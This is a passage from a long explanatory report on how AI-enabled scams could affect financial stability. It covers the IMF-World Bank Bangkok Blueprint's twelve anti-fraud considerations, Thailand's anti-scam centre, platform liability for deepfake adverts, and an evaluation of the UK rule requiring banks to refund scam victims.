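AI could make such rumours cheaper to produce and spread. In late 2024 the Financial Stability Board warned that generative AI could help people start bank runs. A few months later two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, showed people in the UK AI-generated stories and jokes about unsafe banks. Of the 500 people polled, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and another 27.2% somewhat likely, according to Tech Monitor. The firms combined these answers with average deposits and the price of social media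 advertising to estimate that £10 of adverts could lead customers to move up to £1 million.

This estimate is much too high as a forecast. The firms projected that 1,000 adverts could move at least 405 people to act, but advertisers are usually pleased if one viewer in a hundred clicks. Someone questioned straight after reading a story for a survey is paying far more attention than someone scrolling past it on a phone. The phone user may also see the bank's denial, or remember that the state insures deposits up to a limit. But if only one viewer in a hundred moved any money, £10 of adverts would still shift about £25,000 by the same arithmetic, so an attacker could do damage even if the estimate were far too high. The head of financial crime at Revolut, a London financial technology firm, told Reuters that he thought such an event unlikely but possible.

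Spreading such a rumour is fraud only if someone profits from it, for instance by betting that the bank's shares will fall. The British test is therefore evidence about AI-driven panic, and only indirectly about the scams Georgieva and Bailey discussed in Bangkok.

### A slow loss of use

CGAP argues that fraud threatens financial stability by eroding consumers' trust in financial firms. The World Bank's summary of the Blueprint lists job creation and economic growth among the benefits at risk, and these could be lost even if no bank ran into sudden trouble.

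Fraud could shrink saving and credit across a whole economy only if a great many people left their banks or used them less, and surveys show little sign of that so far. Those people would also have to hold a substantial share of all deposits and keep the money as cash instead of moving it to another bank, and banks would have to be unable to replace the lost deposits.

When fraud drives people away from banks, the effect on the banks depends heavily on how much money those people had deposited. In a hypothetical country with 20 million depositors and $40 billion in deposits, the average balance is $2,000. If one million people with average balances (5% of depositors) withdrew their money, the banks would lose $2 billion, or 5% of their deposits. If those million people were street traders with $50 each, the banks would lose $50 million, or about 0.1%, which they could easily borrow from each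 other or from the central bank.

The people Georgieva worried about are mostly in the second group. If they left, the total supply of credit would barely change, but borrowing could become much harder for them because they would no longer have digital sales records. Their leaving would also hurt a rural cooperative that gets most of its money from small savers. Her argument about food sellers is therefore much stronger as an argument about development than about financial stability.

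A slow retreat by small savers might still make a sudden crisis more likely. The IMF thought large institutional depositors were especially likely to withdraw their money quickly if a cyber incident disrupted payments. If banks replaced small savers' lost deposits with institutions' money, they would depend more on the customers most likely to run. The retreat would have to be far larger than any yet measured for this to happen.

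The Basel Committee drew the trade-off between the benefits of digital finance and fraud as a curve. One end, labelled "Wild west", is a highly digital system with many benefits and a great deal of fraud. The other, labelled "Stability of the graveyard", is a mainly paper-based system with little digital fraud. Households that return to cash move their country towards the paper-based end. They leave scammers less to steal, which would partly limit the retreat from digital finance, but they also lose its cheaper payments and wider access.

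### Scams and break-ins

When Georgieva and Bailey discussed AI and financial stability in 2026, they mostly talked about cyberattacks or the AI investment boom. In April, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because the model was so good at finding security flaws, and American regulators called an emergency meeting with the heads of big banks. Georgieva then told CBS News that the world could not protect the international monetary system "against massive cyber risks", according to AFP's *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* (2026).

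Bailey's August letter to the G20 was also about cyberattacks. The Financial Stability Board's summary, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), reports his warning that they could undermine confidence across markets but doesn't mention fraud. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’ to global financial* (Martin, 2026) quotes Bailey's advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

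His September speech came closer to the Bangkok warning. At a dinner of the board that oversees the City of London Police, he said first hearing about advances in frontier AI had been "one of those OMG moments", and called for more specialist expertise. Hunt and Koopman (2026), in *Andrew Bailey*, present the speech as a warning about financial crime, which includes fraud, though their headline is about cyber crime.

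EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that in November Bailey said markets might overestimate the returns from AI, or the returns might arrive late. He said a loss of public trust in AI could also lower asset values, and he described cyberattacks as a further danger. A fall in AI shares could cause a financial crisis even without fraud.

An attack on a bank's systems threatens the financial system more than a scam on its customers does, because it can hit many firms at once. Scams cause thousands of separate losses, spread over many banks and days, so a bank can roughly predict next year's total and set money aside. Losses from an attack on shared technology are not spread out in this way. The IMF found that more than half of the IT providers to the world's most important banks supply at least two of them. In December 2023, a ransomware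 attack on one cloud provider, Trellance, caused outages at 60 American credit unions.

AI's skill at breaking into computers is weak evidence about scams, just as a record year for romance scams would be weak evidence that payment networks are about to fail. Each kind of evidence is most relevant to the other risk when criminals break into a bank to defraud its customers. The Basel Committee describes how this could work. Criminals obtain an administrator's login for a mobile banking app and replace customers' phone numbers with their own, so that they receive the bank's one-time passcodes. They then raise the limits on the accounts and transfer the money out.

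If AI let criminals do this at many banks in the same week, the losses would no longer be small and scattered. The banks would probably have to repay customers, who had done nothing wrong, and depositors at other banks would have good reason to be afraid. This is how fraud could most plausibly become the systemic risk that Georgieva described. The Committee found the consequences for financial stability hard to assess because national supervisors don't collect data on cyber incidents at banks in a common form.

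## What does the Bangkok Blueprint ask countries to do?

The Bangkok Blueprint asks governments to put one agency in charge of fighting fraud, banks to build checks into their products and share information about suspicious payments, and countries to freeze stolen money for one another. These requests are not binding. Most of the measures would work the same way against fraud that doesn't involve AI.

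### From Bali to Bangkok

At their 2018 annual meetings in Bali, the IMF and the World Bank launched the Bali Fintech Agenda, a set of policy points for countries that wanted to develop digital finance while managing its risks. The World Bank presents the Blueprint as a response to the fraud that has spread since then.

Thailand, the host of the 2026 meetings, proposed the new document. In January, The Nation reported, Vitai said the whole world recognised the problem, but international cooperation, research and practical guidelines were still limited. Thailand had therefore begun talks with the IMF and the World Bank. By June, according to The Nation, the Bank of Thailand ranked digital fraud as the most pressing of three risks to the region's financial systems, ahead of their resilience and the growth of "walled" digital networks that exclude vulnerable users.

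The Blueprint came out nine months after Vitai's remarks, which is quick for an international document. It probably helped that no country had to sign it. The Blueprint may simply be named after the place that hosted the meetings, as the Bali agenda was, though Posttoday attributes the name to Thailand's success in reducing fraud losses.

### The twelve considerations

IMF and World Bank staff call their recommendations "key considerations" and group them into five pillars. Considerations 1 and 2 cover strategy and law, 3 to 6 cover fraud from prevention to recovery, 7 to 9 use existing rules against crime and cyberattacks, 10 and 11 cover cooperation, and 12 covers consumers. The descriptions in this table come from Thai PBS, from springnews' *รู้จัก Bangkok Blueprint แผนโลก 5 เสาหลัก สกัดแก๊งไซเบอร์ข้ามชาติ* (2026), and, for the last one, from Chiraprapa (2026), in *“Bangkok Blueprint”ผลงานสำคัญของธปท.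 ใน 2026 IMF-World Bank Group Annual Meetings*. The right-hand column lists the bodies that would normally have the power to act, though each country would divide the work differently.

| Consideration | What it means in practice | Who would mostly have to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National strategy | Assess the risks afresh, name a lead agency, set measurable targets | Government |
| 2. Law and supervision | Let officials share information promptly, freeze and trace money, and get it back to victims | Parliament, regulators |
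| 3. Safe design | Build identity checks and live payment screening into services | Banks, payment firms |
| 4. Prevention | Look for weak points together and adapt as scams change | Banks, platforms, telecoms firms |
| 5. Detection | Compare unusual activity across banks in real time | Banks, payment systems |
| 6. Response and recovery | Stop the money, suspend accounts, treat victims fairly | Banks, police |
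| 7. Cybersecurity | Set security standards for financial firms and the systems they share | Regulators, banks |
| 8. Anti-money-laundering rules | Check customers strictly and follow suspicious money | Banks, financial intelligence units |
| 9. Criminal enforcement | Prosecute major cross-border gangs, seize assets, publicise arrests | Police, prosecutors |
| 10. Cooperation at home | Bring banks, telecoms firms, platforms and police together | All of them |
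| 11. Cooperation abroad | Exchange leads and freeze money across borders | Governments, police, banks |
| 12. Consumer protection | Raise awareness and help people protect themselves | Regulators, banks |

(A financial intelligence unit is the government office that receives banks' reports of suspicious payments.)

Many countries don't have a lead agency for tackling fraud. Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation, complains that typically no single department or minister is responsible for coordinating banks, telecoms firms, technology companies and police. Without a coordinator, each of them can treat a scam as somebody else's problem.

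Measurable targets are harder to get right. A ministry that promises to cut reported losses by a third can meet that target by reducing fraud or by making complaints harder to file. A survey could in theory show which had happened, but two surveys of American adults differed almost fourfold on how many people had lost money to scams. A government would do better to track several measures, such as complaints, bank records and a survey with the same questions every year.

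Changes to the law matter most for how quickly banks can act. A bank that freezes an account on suspicion may break its contract with the customer, and sharing the customer's details with another bank may break privacy law. If the law doesn't clearly protect a bank that acts in good faith, its lawyers are likely to tell it to wait, and the money will be gone before it acts.

The scam in Leeds can show how the considerations on prevention, detection and response fit together. If the social media company had passed the advertisement's web address to the banks, they could have warned their customers about the site. The woman's banking app could have paused the £8,000 payment, because she had paid that account only once before, and only £200. If customers of three other banks had paid the same mule account that week, a shared system could have detected the pattern, which no single bank could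 see. When she rang for help, her bank could have used an agreed procedure to freeze the money at the receiving bank and at any bank it had since been moved to. Each of these steps can fail, and each adds some delay or inconvenience for honest customers.

The Blueprint also makes fair treatment of victims part of the response to fraud. Georgieva made a similar point on the panel, where Posttoday reported that she called for a fair system of compensation. Governments still have to decide how much of their losses victims should get back, and from whom.

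Countries can build on the anti-money-laundering rules in the third pillar instead of starting again. Banks already have to know who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and a mule account leaves much the same traces whether the money comes from drug sales or from defrauding a pensioner. Cybersecurity standards, by contrast, protect against hacking rather than scams.

Publicising arrests is meant to deter other criminals. It could easily go wrong in the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, where most of the low-level workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed were survivors of human trafficking. Police can present many such workers at a press conference without affecting the gang's owners, who can find replacements.

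The World Bank describes all 12 considerations as important and lists them in no order of priority. It does suggest that countries first assess their risks and the gaps in their defences, then set up a strategy with a legal basis. This order makes sense for a government starting from nothing, but following it too literally could delay cheap and useful measures for years, such as a hotline between banks, which doesn't have to wait for a national strategy.

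### Where AI comes in

The speakers in Bangkok emphasised AI more than the Blueprint does. Ekniti talked about deepfakes, Georgieva about AI's effect on the scale of fraud, and Bailey about AI agents. Neither the official summary nor the published descriptions of the 12 considerations mention AI as a threat or a defence.

It makes sense to write a framework this way because freezing a mule account works the same whether a person or a language model talked to the victim, so the rule won't go out of date when the next model comes out. AI did come up elsewhere at the meetings. Chiraprapa reports that participants at a 17 October seminar with the Group of Thirty, a body of senior figures in finance and economics, thought AI could create new kinds of risk and that regulators would have to adapt to them.

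AI would also do much of the detection, even where nobody mentions it, because bank staff can't compare millions of payments with those at other banks in real time. PYMNTS's *IMF Says AI Can Win Fraud Fight if Banks Start Sharing Data* links AI to data sharing in its title. Sharing helps because detection models learn from past frauds, and a single bank has records only of frauds against its own customers.

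Still, AI makes some of the considerations harder to carry out. It weakens the face checks that safe design often relies on. Awareness campaigns that still tell people to look for bad spelling may do more harm than good, because a well-written scam message could then seem safe.

The larger omission may be the AI companies. The World Bank wants governments to work with private firms such as financial institutions, payment infrastructures, telecoms providers and digital platforms, but it doesn't name AI developers, unless they count as platforms. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have found scam gangs among their users and have seen the gangs' scripts, false documents and, in one case, targets for each victim. A bank could use that information to recognise a scam when a customer is about to pay. At present the AI companies choose what to publish and when, often months after the fact.

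### Advice that binds nobody

The World Bank describes the Blueprint as a nonprescriptive framework that national authorities should adapt to their own conditions. The Blueprint sets no deadlines or penalties. Newspapers made it sound firmer. The Star's *IMF, World Bank tout Bangkok Blueprint against digital fraud* (2026) called it a "global roadmap", and springnews called it an action plan and wrote about what each country must do.

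The Blueprint could gain some influence through the institutions that wrote it. IMF and World Bank staff will use it in their work on fraud, talks with national authorities and contributions to international standards. IMF economists regularly review the economy of almost every member country, so they will have opportunities to ask finance ministers who in their government is in charge of fighting fraud. Ministers who have no answer will be embarrassed but will face no other consequence.

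According to Thai PBS, Thailand wants bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force and the Financial Stability Board to take the work forward, for instance by agreeing common standards for sharing data between countries. The task force can put pressure on countries because it publishes lists of those with weak controls on money laundering, and foreign banks become warier of doing business with listed countries. If it added parts of the Blueprint to the standards it checks countries against, they would have a strong reason to comply. Until then, the Blueprint depends on governments that already want to act.

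### Thailand's own record

Thailand had put much of this into practice before the Blueprint existed. Its best-known measure is the anti-scam centre that victims reach by dialling 1441. Police, banks, telecoms firms and anti-money-laundering officials work together there, so a victim doesn't have to persuade each one separately to act while the money is being moved. Thai banks also use a database, the Central Fraud Registry, to share information about mule accounts and lists of suspects with one another and the police. Customers have to pass extra identity checks, such as a face scan.

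Kant credited the centre with cutting victims' losses by more than 42%. The accounts of her speech don't give a baseline for that cut, but Posttoday has the national figures.

| Period | Losses to fraud in Thailand |
|---|---|
| 2024 | More than 43 billion baht |
| 2025 | 32 billion baht |
| First half of 2026 | Just over 9 billion baht |

Losses fell by about a quarter between 2024 and 2025. Kant may well have been comparing the first half of 2026 with an average half of 2025, since a fall from 16 billion baht (half the 2025 total) to 9.2 billion is 42.5%. Compared with an average half of 2024, the fall is well over 50%. A politician could honestly cite any of these large improvements.

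It is harder to show that the centre caused the fall, because it opened in November 2023 and losses in 2024, its first full year, were the highest of the three periods. The centre may have needed time to work well, or later measures may have done more to reduce losses. People may also have reported fewer of their losses. The survey estimate of 110 billion baht that The Star reported in 2025 is more than three times the official total for that year, so much fraud may be missing from the official count.

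The gangs may also have turned to other countries. Recorded losses in Thailand fell in 2025, but the UN's estimate for the wider region rose well above its level of two years earlier. A gang in Poipet that finds Thai accounts hard to use can advertise to Indonesians instead, as the operators of the dating scam did from elsewhere in Cambodia. Losses could therefore fall in Thailand without falling across the region.

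The Bank of Thailand has gone beyond advice in its own country and issued binding rules. Mondaq's *Thailand issues mandatory guidelines enhancing digital fraud controls* reports that they cover banks, other financial institutions and firms that provide electronic transfers. Directors and senior executives must adopt an end-to-end policy for managing fraud. Lower-risk firms have more freedom. For example, an e-money company that doesn't offer transfers can match its fraud monitoring to its level of risk.

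In September 2026 the Bank announced measures against large movements of cash and gold. Banks will have to look more closely at cash deposits above 5 million baht (roughly $150,000), and people who pay cash for gold bars will face stricter limits from 10 million baht, according to FinTech Global's *Thailand’s central bank moves to choke off digital fraud*. The measures target launderers, since few victims send that much. Launderers like gold because it is compact and easy to sell, and has no account history. A gang can stay under the limits by making several smaller deposits, so banks also have to watch for that.

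Posttoday partly credits controls on cash and gold for lower losses. The September measures came too late to have affected the first half of the year, so any effect must have come from earlier controls.

### Lessons from four places

The Bank of Thailand and its research arm, the Puey Ungphakorn Institute for Economic Research, wrote a companion paper, *The Bangkok Blueprint in Action*. It draws on policies in Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Criminals in all four places manipulated their victims, used social media and moved the money quickly, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of Thailand, IMF and World Bank Group Launch Fraud-Resilient Finance Blueprint* (2026).

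According to Chiraprapa's summary of the paper's main lessons, governments should involve every sector, work with other countries and try to stop fraud early. They should also use several layers of protection, because no single measure is enough, and balance security against convenience and access.

The last lesson matters most for the people Georgieva worried about. A face scan that is a small nuisance to an office worker with a new phone may be impossible for an elderly food seller with a cracked camera, or for a woman who shares a phone with her husband. If strict checks lead such people to give up on digital payments, the checks will have caused the harm Georgieva feared from fraud.

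Vitai told the launch that Asia's experience offers practical lessons for countries to adapt, AsiaOne reported. Some will be easier to apply elsewhere than others. Hong Kong and Singapore are rich and compact, with strong regulators and few large banks. Even Malaysia and Thailand have far more money for this work than most of the countries where mobile money is spreading fastest. Rwanda, whose central bank governor sat on the panel, could set up a shared list of mule accounts fairly cheaply, but would find it harder to pay for a round-the-clock centre with staff from every bank and phone company. The Bank of Thailand was also partly judging its own policies, so an independent assessment of how well they worked would be useful.

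### Platforms and scam compounds

Bailey complained in Bangkok that social media companies bear little responsibility for fraud. Ekniti agreed that telecoms firms and digital platforms must share responsibility, and said that everyone involved should help victims recover their money, according to ThaiPublica. The World Bank's summary also calls for coordination and accountability from platforms. But the Blueprint concentrates on the financial sector and treats platforms mainly as a matter of cooperation. It can't create a duty to check who is paying for an advertisement, because only national law can do that.

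This is a serious weakness, since platforms earn money from fraudulent advertisements. The officials most likely to read the Blueprint work in central banks and finance ministries, and many have no power over social media companies. Even Thailand's mandatory guidelines apply only to the financial industry. Cifas, writing about fraud policy in general, says that when governments rely on voluntary industry initiatives, they usually get a "patchwork of disjointed efforts that criminals easily exploit".

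The gangs themselves are even harder to reach. In *“曼谷蓝图”发布，呼吁跨境联手反诈*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Liu Ge (2026) writes that analysts believe the main difficulty is now tracing the money, breaking up the compounds and guarding against deepfakes, rather than finding scammers. The compounds along the borders of Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia combine human trafficking, money laundering and AI customer service. One country can't get rid of them by closing those on its own soil, because the managers can take their phones, scripts and lists of victims and reopen across the border.

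Armed groups control some of these borderlands. Elsewhere, officials may protect a compound and take a share of its income. A framework helps a government that wants to stop fraud but doesn't know how. It can do little for one that doesn't govern the area where the gangs work, and it won't persuade officials who profit from them. RUSI's *Authorised Payment Fraud* (2026), a guide for policymakers, has almost as many pages on what countries need to carry out its measures as on the design of those measures, which seems about right.

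Even governments that are willing to cooperate are slow. Suppose the £8,000 from Leeds goes to an account in a second country and then to a cryptocurrency exchange in a third. To stop the money, the British bank needs a contact at the foreign bank who answers at once, and the foreign bank needs the legal right to freeze a customer's money at the British bank's request. If the case has to go through a formal request between governments, it can take months. Consideration 11 addresses this problem, and it is probably where an international document could add most, because no country can solve it alone. But it works only if the country where the money arrives has agreed to take part, and gangs will look for countries that haven't.

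Earlier promises in the region give some reason for doubt. In January 2025, digital ministers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) approved a Bangkok Digital Declaration, pledging to cooperate more closely against online scams and to let data flow freely within the region, according to Biometric Update's *ASEAN countries discuss digital fraud prevention in Bangkok*. Scam gangs still took at least $88 billion from people in Asia and the Pacific that year. The declaration didn't bring quick relief, though losses might have been higher without it and one year is a short trial.

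### Why make it voluntary?

The IMF and the World Bank had little choice but to ask for countries' cooperation. They can attach conditions to their loans, but they have no general power to tell members how to police fraud or regulate telecoms firms. A treaty could create binding duties, but governments would need years to negotiate it, and the countries that shelter scam compounds could refuse to sign.

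Liu argues that because ASEAN members have different laws and data rules, common goals that each country meets in its own way suit them better than a uniform code. One country might let banks share customers' details directly, while another might require a regulator to hold the database. Both could still freeze mule accounts within an hour.

Strict common rules could also force governments to spend money on measures that don't suit them. CGAP calls for investment in the capabilities of authorities in emerging and developing economies, and an obligation alone wouldn't train investigators. A poor country under pressure to comply might write an impressive strategy and never carry it out.

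A voluntary document can still be demanding. *Enhancing cross-border payments*, an industry paper that the BIS published in 2026, sets out payment specialists' own considerations for fighting fraud in fast cross-border payments. The specialists chose ambitious goals because "a less aspiring approach would lack clarity of vision, pace, and direction". Governments could likewise agree to publish, every year, how quickly their banks freeze reported accounts and how much money victims get back. The slower countries would then see how they compare with others, even without penalties.

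By early December 2026, seven weeks after the launch, Thailand was the only country whose government had clearly committed itself to the Blueprint. Springnews reported that its finance ministry was confident it could push all 12 considerations forward, and Thailand had the advantage of starting years earlier. Adoption elsewhere will be hard to see, because a country adopts the Blueprint by changing its own laws and doesn't have to say why. If Kenya or Peru opens a centre like 1441 next year, it may be unclear whether it followed the Blueprint or just heard that Thailand's centre worked.

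## Who should pay when someone is defrauded?

British banks have had to repay most victims of authorised fraud since October 2024. Losses have fallen since then, and there is little sign so far that customers have become careless. The social media companies where many of these scams begin owe British victims nothing. Bailey objected to this in Bangkok, and his case is strongest for scams that begin with advertisements the platforms sold.

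He said platforms are open to everybody but have "no real liability" for their content. He contrasted them with newspapers, which are legally responsible for what they publish, and said fighting fraud "cannot be done by finance alone", Koopman reported.

The comparison with newspapers fits a platform's advertisements better than its users' posts. When a platform sells an advertisement, it acts much as a newspaper does. It takes the money, has a chance to look at the advertisement first, and decides which users will see it. But nobody at a social media company has read most of its users' posts, whereas an editor chooses what a newspaper prints.

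### The fight that never happened

In early June 2026, X users began to see advertisements in which Farage punched Bailey or threw a glass of water at him on the set of *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme. The Lead's *The Farage v Bank of England scam* traces where some of them led. Each came from a "verified" account, which on X means that the user pays for a subscription. Each linked to a second post, and only that post linked to a fake BBC article, so anyone at X who checked only the advertisement would have missed the link to the scam. The article recommended a trading platform called Garlinex, whose website was 37 days old but displayed a year of results.

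Siddharth Venkataramakrishnan (2026) describes another version in a Financial Times column, which the newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic as *عصر الاحتيال بالخطاب الشعبوي*. This version promised up to £7,500 a month from an initial £25. The trading platform, Ledgerholm, displayed a fake registration number for the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator. When the columnist signed up, a man calling himself Thomas rang him and hung up as soon as he was asked about the fraudulent advertisement.

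In the fake articles, Farage accused the Bank of England of hiding sophisticated trading algorithms from the public and sharing them with its "allies" in the elite. The Bangkok warning was that fraud destroys trust, but distrust may also lead to fraud, since these scammers were looking for people who had already lost trust. Venkataramakrishnan cites a 2024 survey in which only 36% of Britons thought most financial firms dealt with them honestly and openly.

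The Bank reported the advertisements to X, according to IBTimes UK's *Nigel Farage Slams Deepfake X Ads* (2026). A Telegraph report included in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1527* (2026) said the Bank was pressing X to crack down on them. In *Starmer*, Alencar (2026) reported for the newspaper City AM that the fact-checking organisation Full Fact had found 100 posts showing the fight. The prime minister's spokesman said technology firms had a responsibility to tackle such material. Bailey asked users to report the advertisements, which relied on the people the scammers were trying to defraud.

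Removing one advertisement may not stop the advertiser. Venkataramakrishnan found that some pages stayed active and ran new advertisements after platforms removed earlier ones for "unacceptable business practices". Advertisers can also give false information about who they are.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The standard answer among economists and lawyers is that the law should put the cost of a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, because that party will then have a reason to prevent it. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in his work on accidents.

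Suppose a platform takes on 1,000 new financial advertisers a month. It costs £50 to check that an advertiser represents the company it names, or £50,000 for all of them. The checks would catch five scammers, each of whom would otherwise have taken £30,000 from users. That would prevent £150,000 in losses, for a net gain to society of £100,000. But a platform that owes victims nothing would spend £50,000, lose five paying customers and save nothing. If it had to repay half the losses, the checks would save it £75,000 and be worth making.

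Several firms can prevent part of the loss, but none of them sees the whole scam. The victim's bank sees an unusual payment and can delay it. The bank that holds the mule account sees money arrive from strangers and leave within minutes. A platform knows who paid for a scam advertisement, and a telecoms firm can block calls that display a false number or texts that impersonate a bank.

Splitting losses among all the firms involved weakens each one's incentive to prevent fraud, even though it sounds fair. If two banks split every loss equally, a check that costs one of them £60 and prevents a £100 loss saves that bank only £50. The check is worthwhile for society, but the bank would lose £10 by making it. If a platform and a telecoms firm also paid equal shares, the bank would save only £25.

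The law can avoid this by making a firm pay only if it neglected a specific duty. A firm could then escape liability entirely by making the £60 check. But someone has to decide whether each firm did enough, and if every firm did, the victim gets nothing.

The main argument against repaying victims is that they can also prevent losses. People take more risks when somebody else bears the cost, which economists call moral hazard. A shopper who half suspects that a very cheap pair of trainers is a scam may buy them anyway if the bank will refund her. Customers may also make false claims, for instance by sending money to a friend and then reporting a scam.

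The argument is weaker for someone who is completely deceived. The woman in Leeds thought she was investing, so she didn't weigh up the risk of fraud and decide that her bank could bear it. AI weakens the argument further, because even a cautious person may not realise that a voice is cloned. But customers can still hang up and call back, which their bank can't do for them.

There is good evidence that firms do less for victims when they don't have to pay. Before the British rule, many large banks had signed a voluntary code on repaying victims. In 2023 the code's signatories repaid 68% of the money their customers lost to authorised fraud, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Other firms, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee, repaid 17%. The banks that held the mule accounts generally paid nothing, even though they were well placed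 to notice those accounts.

### Five sets of rules

RUSI's guide for policymakers names Singapore, the United Kingdom and Australia among the countries with national frameworks against authorised fraud. The European Union and Thailand have also written rules on who bears the loss. The table lists the main terms.

| Place and status | Who pays | When | Limit | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, in force since October 2024 | The sending and receiving payment firms, half each | The customer was deceived and took enough care | £85,000 a claim, less an optional £100 | Payments abroad, to crypto exchanges or between one's own accounts |
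| Singapore, in force since December 2024 | The bank, or failing that the telecoms firm | It failed a listed duty | None | Payments that victims made themselves |
| Australia, passed in February 2025, with duties starting in stages | Banks, telecoms firms and platforms | They failed their duties to combat scams | None in the Act | Losses where every firm did its duty |
| European Union, agreed by negotiators in November 2025, with a transition period | Banks, which can recover money from platforms | The scammer posed as the customer's bank, or the bank lacked required safeguards | None for bank impersonation | Most other scams if the bank had its safeguards in place |
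| Thailand, in force since April 2025 | Banks, telecoms firms and social media companies | They can't show that they met official standards | None stated | Losses where every firm met the standards |

The Leeds scam would end very differently under these rules. In the UK, the woman's bank would normally have to repay her within five business days. She sent £8,200 in total, so she would get back £8,100 if the bank deducted the full £100. Her bank would recover half of that from the bank that held the mule account, and X would pay nothing.

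She would probably get nothing in Singapore, because its framework covers phishing, not her decision to transfer money to a fake adviser. It would have protected her if a fake bank website had stolen her password, the thief had emptied her account and her bank had failed to send the required alerts. The framework also excludes details that victims disclose over the phone, so it wouldn't cover the doctors in Kant's story who gave passcodes to a caller.

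In the European Union, she would have no automatic right to a refund because the scammer didn't pretend to be her bank. She could still claim if the bank had not put the required safeguards in place. A platform that knew about the fraudulent content and left it up would owe the bank money. This gives banks a reason to report scam advertisements quickly, but it does little about advertisements that defraud people before anyone reports them.

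Australia and Thailand come closest to what Bailey wants, since platforms there can owe victims money. They differ in who has to prove what. An Australian victim needs a finding that a firm broke its duties, but she can't see how a platform checked an advertiser. The Thai decree puts the burden of proof on the firm, which holds the records. But if the official standards are easy to meet, a platform can comply with them and still carry many scams.

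Bailey's complaint is therefore accurate about repayment in the UK, but not in every country. The UK does more for victims than the other countries in one important respect, because a bank must repay a covered loss even if it did nothing wrong.

The gaps in the British rules matter, however, because a scammer can choose how the victim pays. If the adviser had persuaded the woman to open an account in her own name at a cryptocurrency exchange and send the money there, her bank would not have had to repay her. There is an exception for transfers between a customer's own accounts if the scammer controlled the second one, but she would need evidence of that.

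### What the British rule has achieved

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which wrote the main British rule, commissioned the evaluation from Frontier, an economics consultancy. The evaluation covered the rule's first year. Frontier interviewed firms and consumer groups and collected data from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of the market for Faster Payments, the system for instant bank transfers.

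Published repayment rates measure different things. Frontier found that firms repaid 65% of all confirmed losses to authorised fraud, up from 54% before the rule. PSR (2026) gives a rate of 88%, or £316 million, for the first 18 months, but only for claims that qualified for repayment. Nearly a third of about 438,300 claims did not qualify. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 97% for claims covered by the rule. The 65% figure is the best guide to how well scam victims as a whole are protected.

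Repayment also depends on the victim's bank. Repayment rates ranged from 21% at one firm to 94% at another, partly because firms recorded their cases differently. Members of the old voluntary code still repaid far more than other firms. Firms judged between 2% and 38% of claimants to be vulnerable, a status that gives claimants extra protection.

Annual losses to authorised fraud over Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million, from their 2023 level. The number of scam payments fell from around 40,000 a month to 35,000, though it rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of smaller scams. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116.

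The banks' trade association, UK Finance, reported a rise in claims in 2025. Both findings can be right because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, while Frontier counted it when the victim paid. Investment scams can take a long time to discover, so many of the cases that banks closed in 2025 began before the rule. For the same reason, Frontier couldn't tell whether the rule had reduced investment scams like the one in Leeds.

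That delay also creates a problem for victims, who have 13 months to report a scam. Refundee, a firm that helps victims recover their money, told Frontier that investment scams took up to 18 months on average to be reported. Its figure comes from 594 of its own cases, which may be harder than most. Still, if a scammer keeps showing a victim fake profits, she could miss the deadline for a refund before she realizes she has been defrauded.

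It is hard to tell whether the rule caused the fall, because it applied to every firm at once and Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison. The best evidence that it did is that fraud fell most at the firms with the most to lose under the rule. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some didn't cut it at all.

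Part of this pattern would probably have appeared anyway, because firms often do better after an unusually bad year and weak defences are easier to improve than strong ones. But the interviews support Frontier's explanation. At one firm that had not signed the voluntary code, the prospect of repaying victims led the chief executive to review the firm's defences. The firm then made investments that included new detection models and a way to hold risky payments, and it called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

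Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting. Their total repayments stayed about the same because they repaid a larger share of a smaller total loss. On these figures, the rule produced a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

Two adjustments wipe out most of that. Frontier estimated that scams not yet reported would add £18 million to the fall in losses. But losses on payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule had simply pushed all of that extra £39 million abroad, the calculation would be:

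£73m + £18m − £39m − (£44m to £56m) = −£4m to £8m

So in the worst case, the rule roughly breaks even. The rule probably didn't cause the whole rise in foreign scams, and the calculation leaves out the distress that victims avoided. Frontier also assumes that fraud would have grown without the rule, partly because of AI. This is plausible, but Frontier did not measure it.

Scams involving payments to crypto exchanges also grew, from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. Most firms had already included such payments in the data from which Frontier calculated the £73 million fall, so subtracting this increase as well would count much of it twice and make the rule look like a failure.

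The rule was also supposed to make people more confident in instant payments, but Frontier found no evidence that it had. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule. A victim who gets her money back may well keep trusting her bank, but the rule can't reassure people who don't know about it, which limits how far it can prevent the loss of trust that Georgieva described.

### Have customers become careless?

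Firms can refuse to repay customers who didn't take enough care, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected her ability to protect herself. According to the PSR, firms rejected 3% of claims for this reason in the first 18 months, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026. Frontier found that firms rejected even fewer for proven dishonesty, 0.2% of all claims by number and 0.5% by value.

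These figures show how often banks can prove carelessness or dishonesty, which is probably less often than either occurs. Firms told Frontier that the standard of care was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its cases under that standard while others rejected none, though their customers are unlikely to differ that much. A few firms suspected that false claims had increased but lacked the evidence to reject them.

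Low awareness of refunds makes this a weak test of moral hazard, since a refund can't lead people to take more risks if they don't know about it. Only about half of victims ask for their money back. If awareness rose to 80%, behaviour might change.

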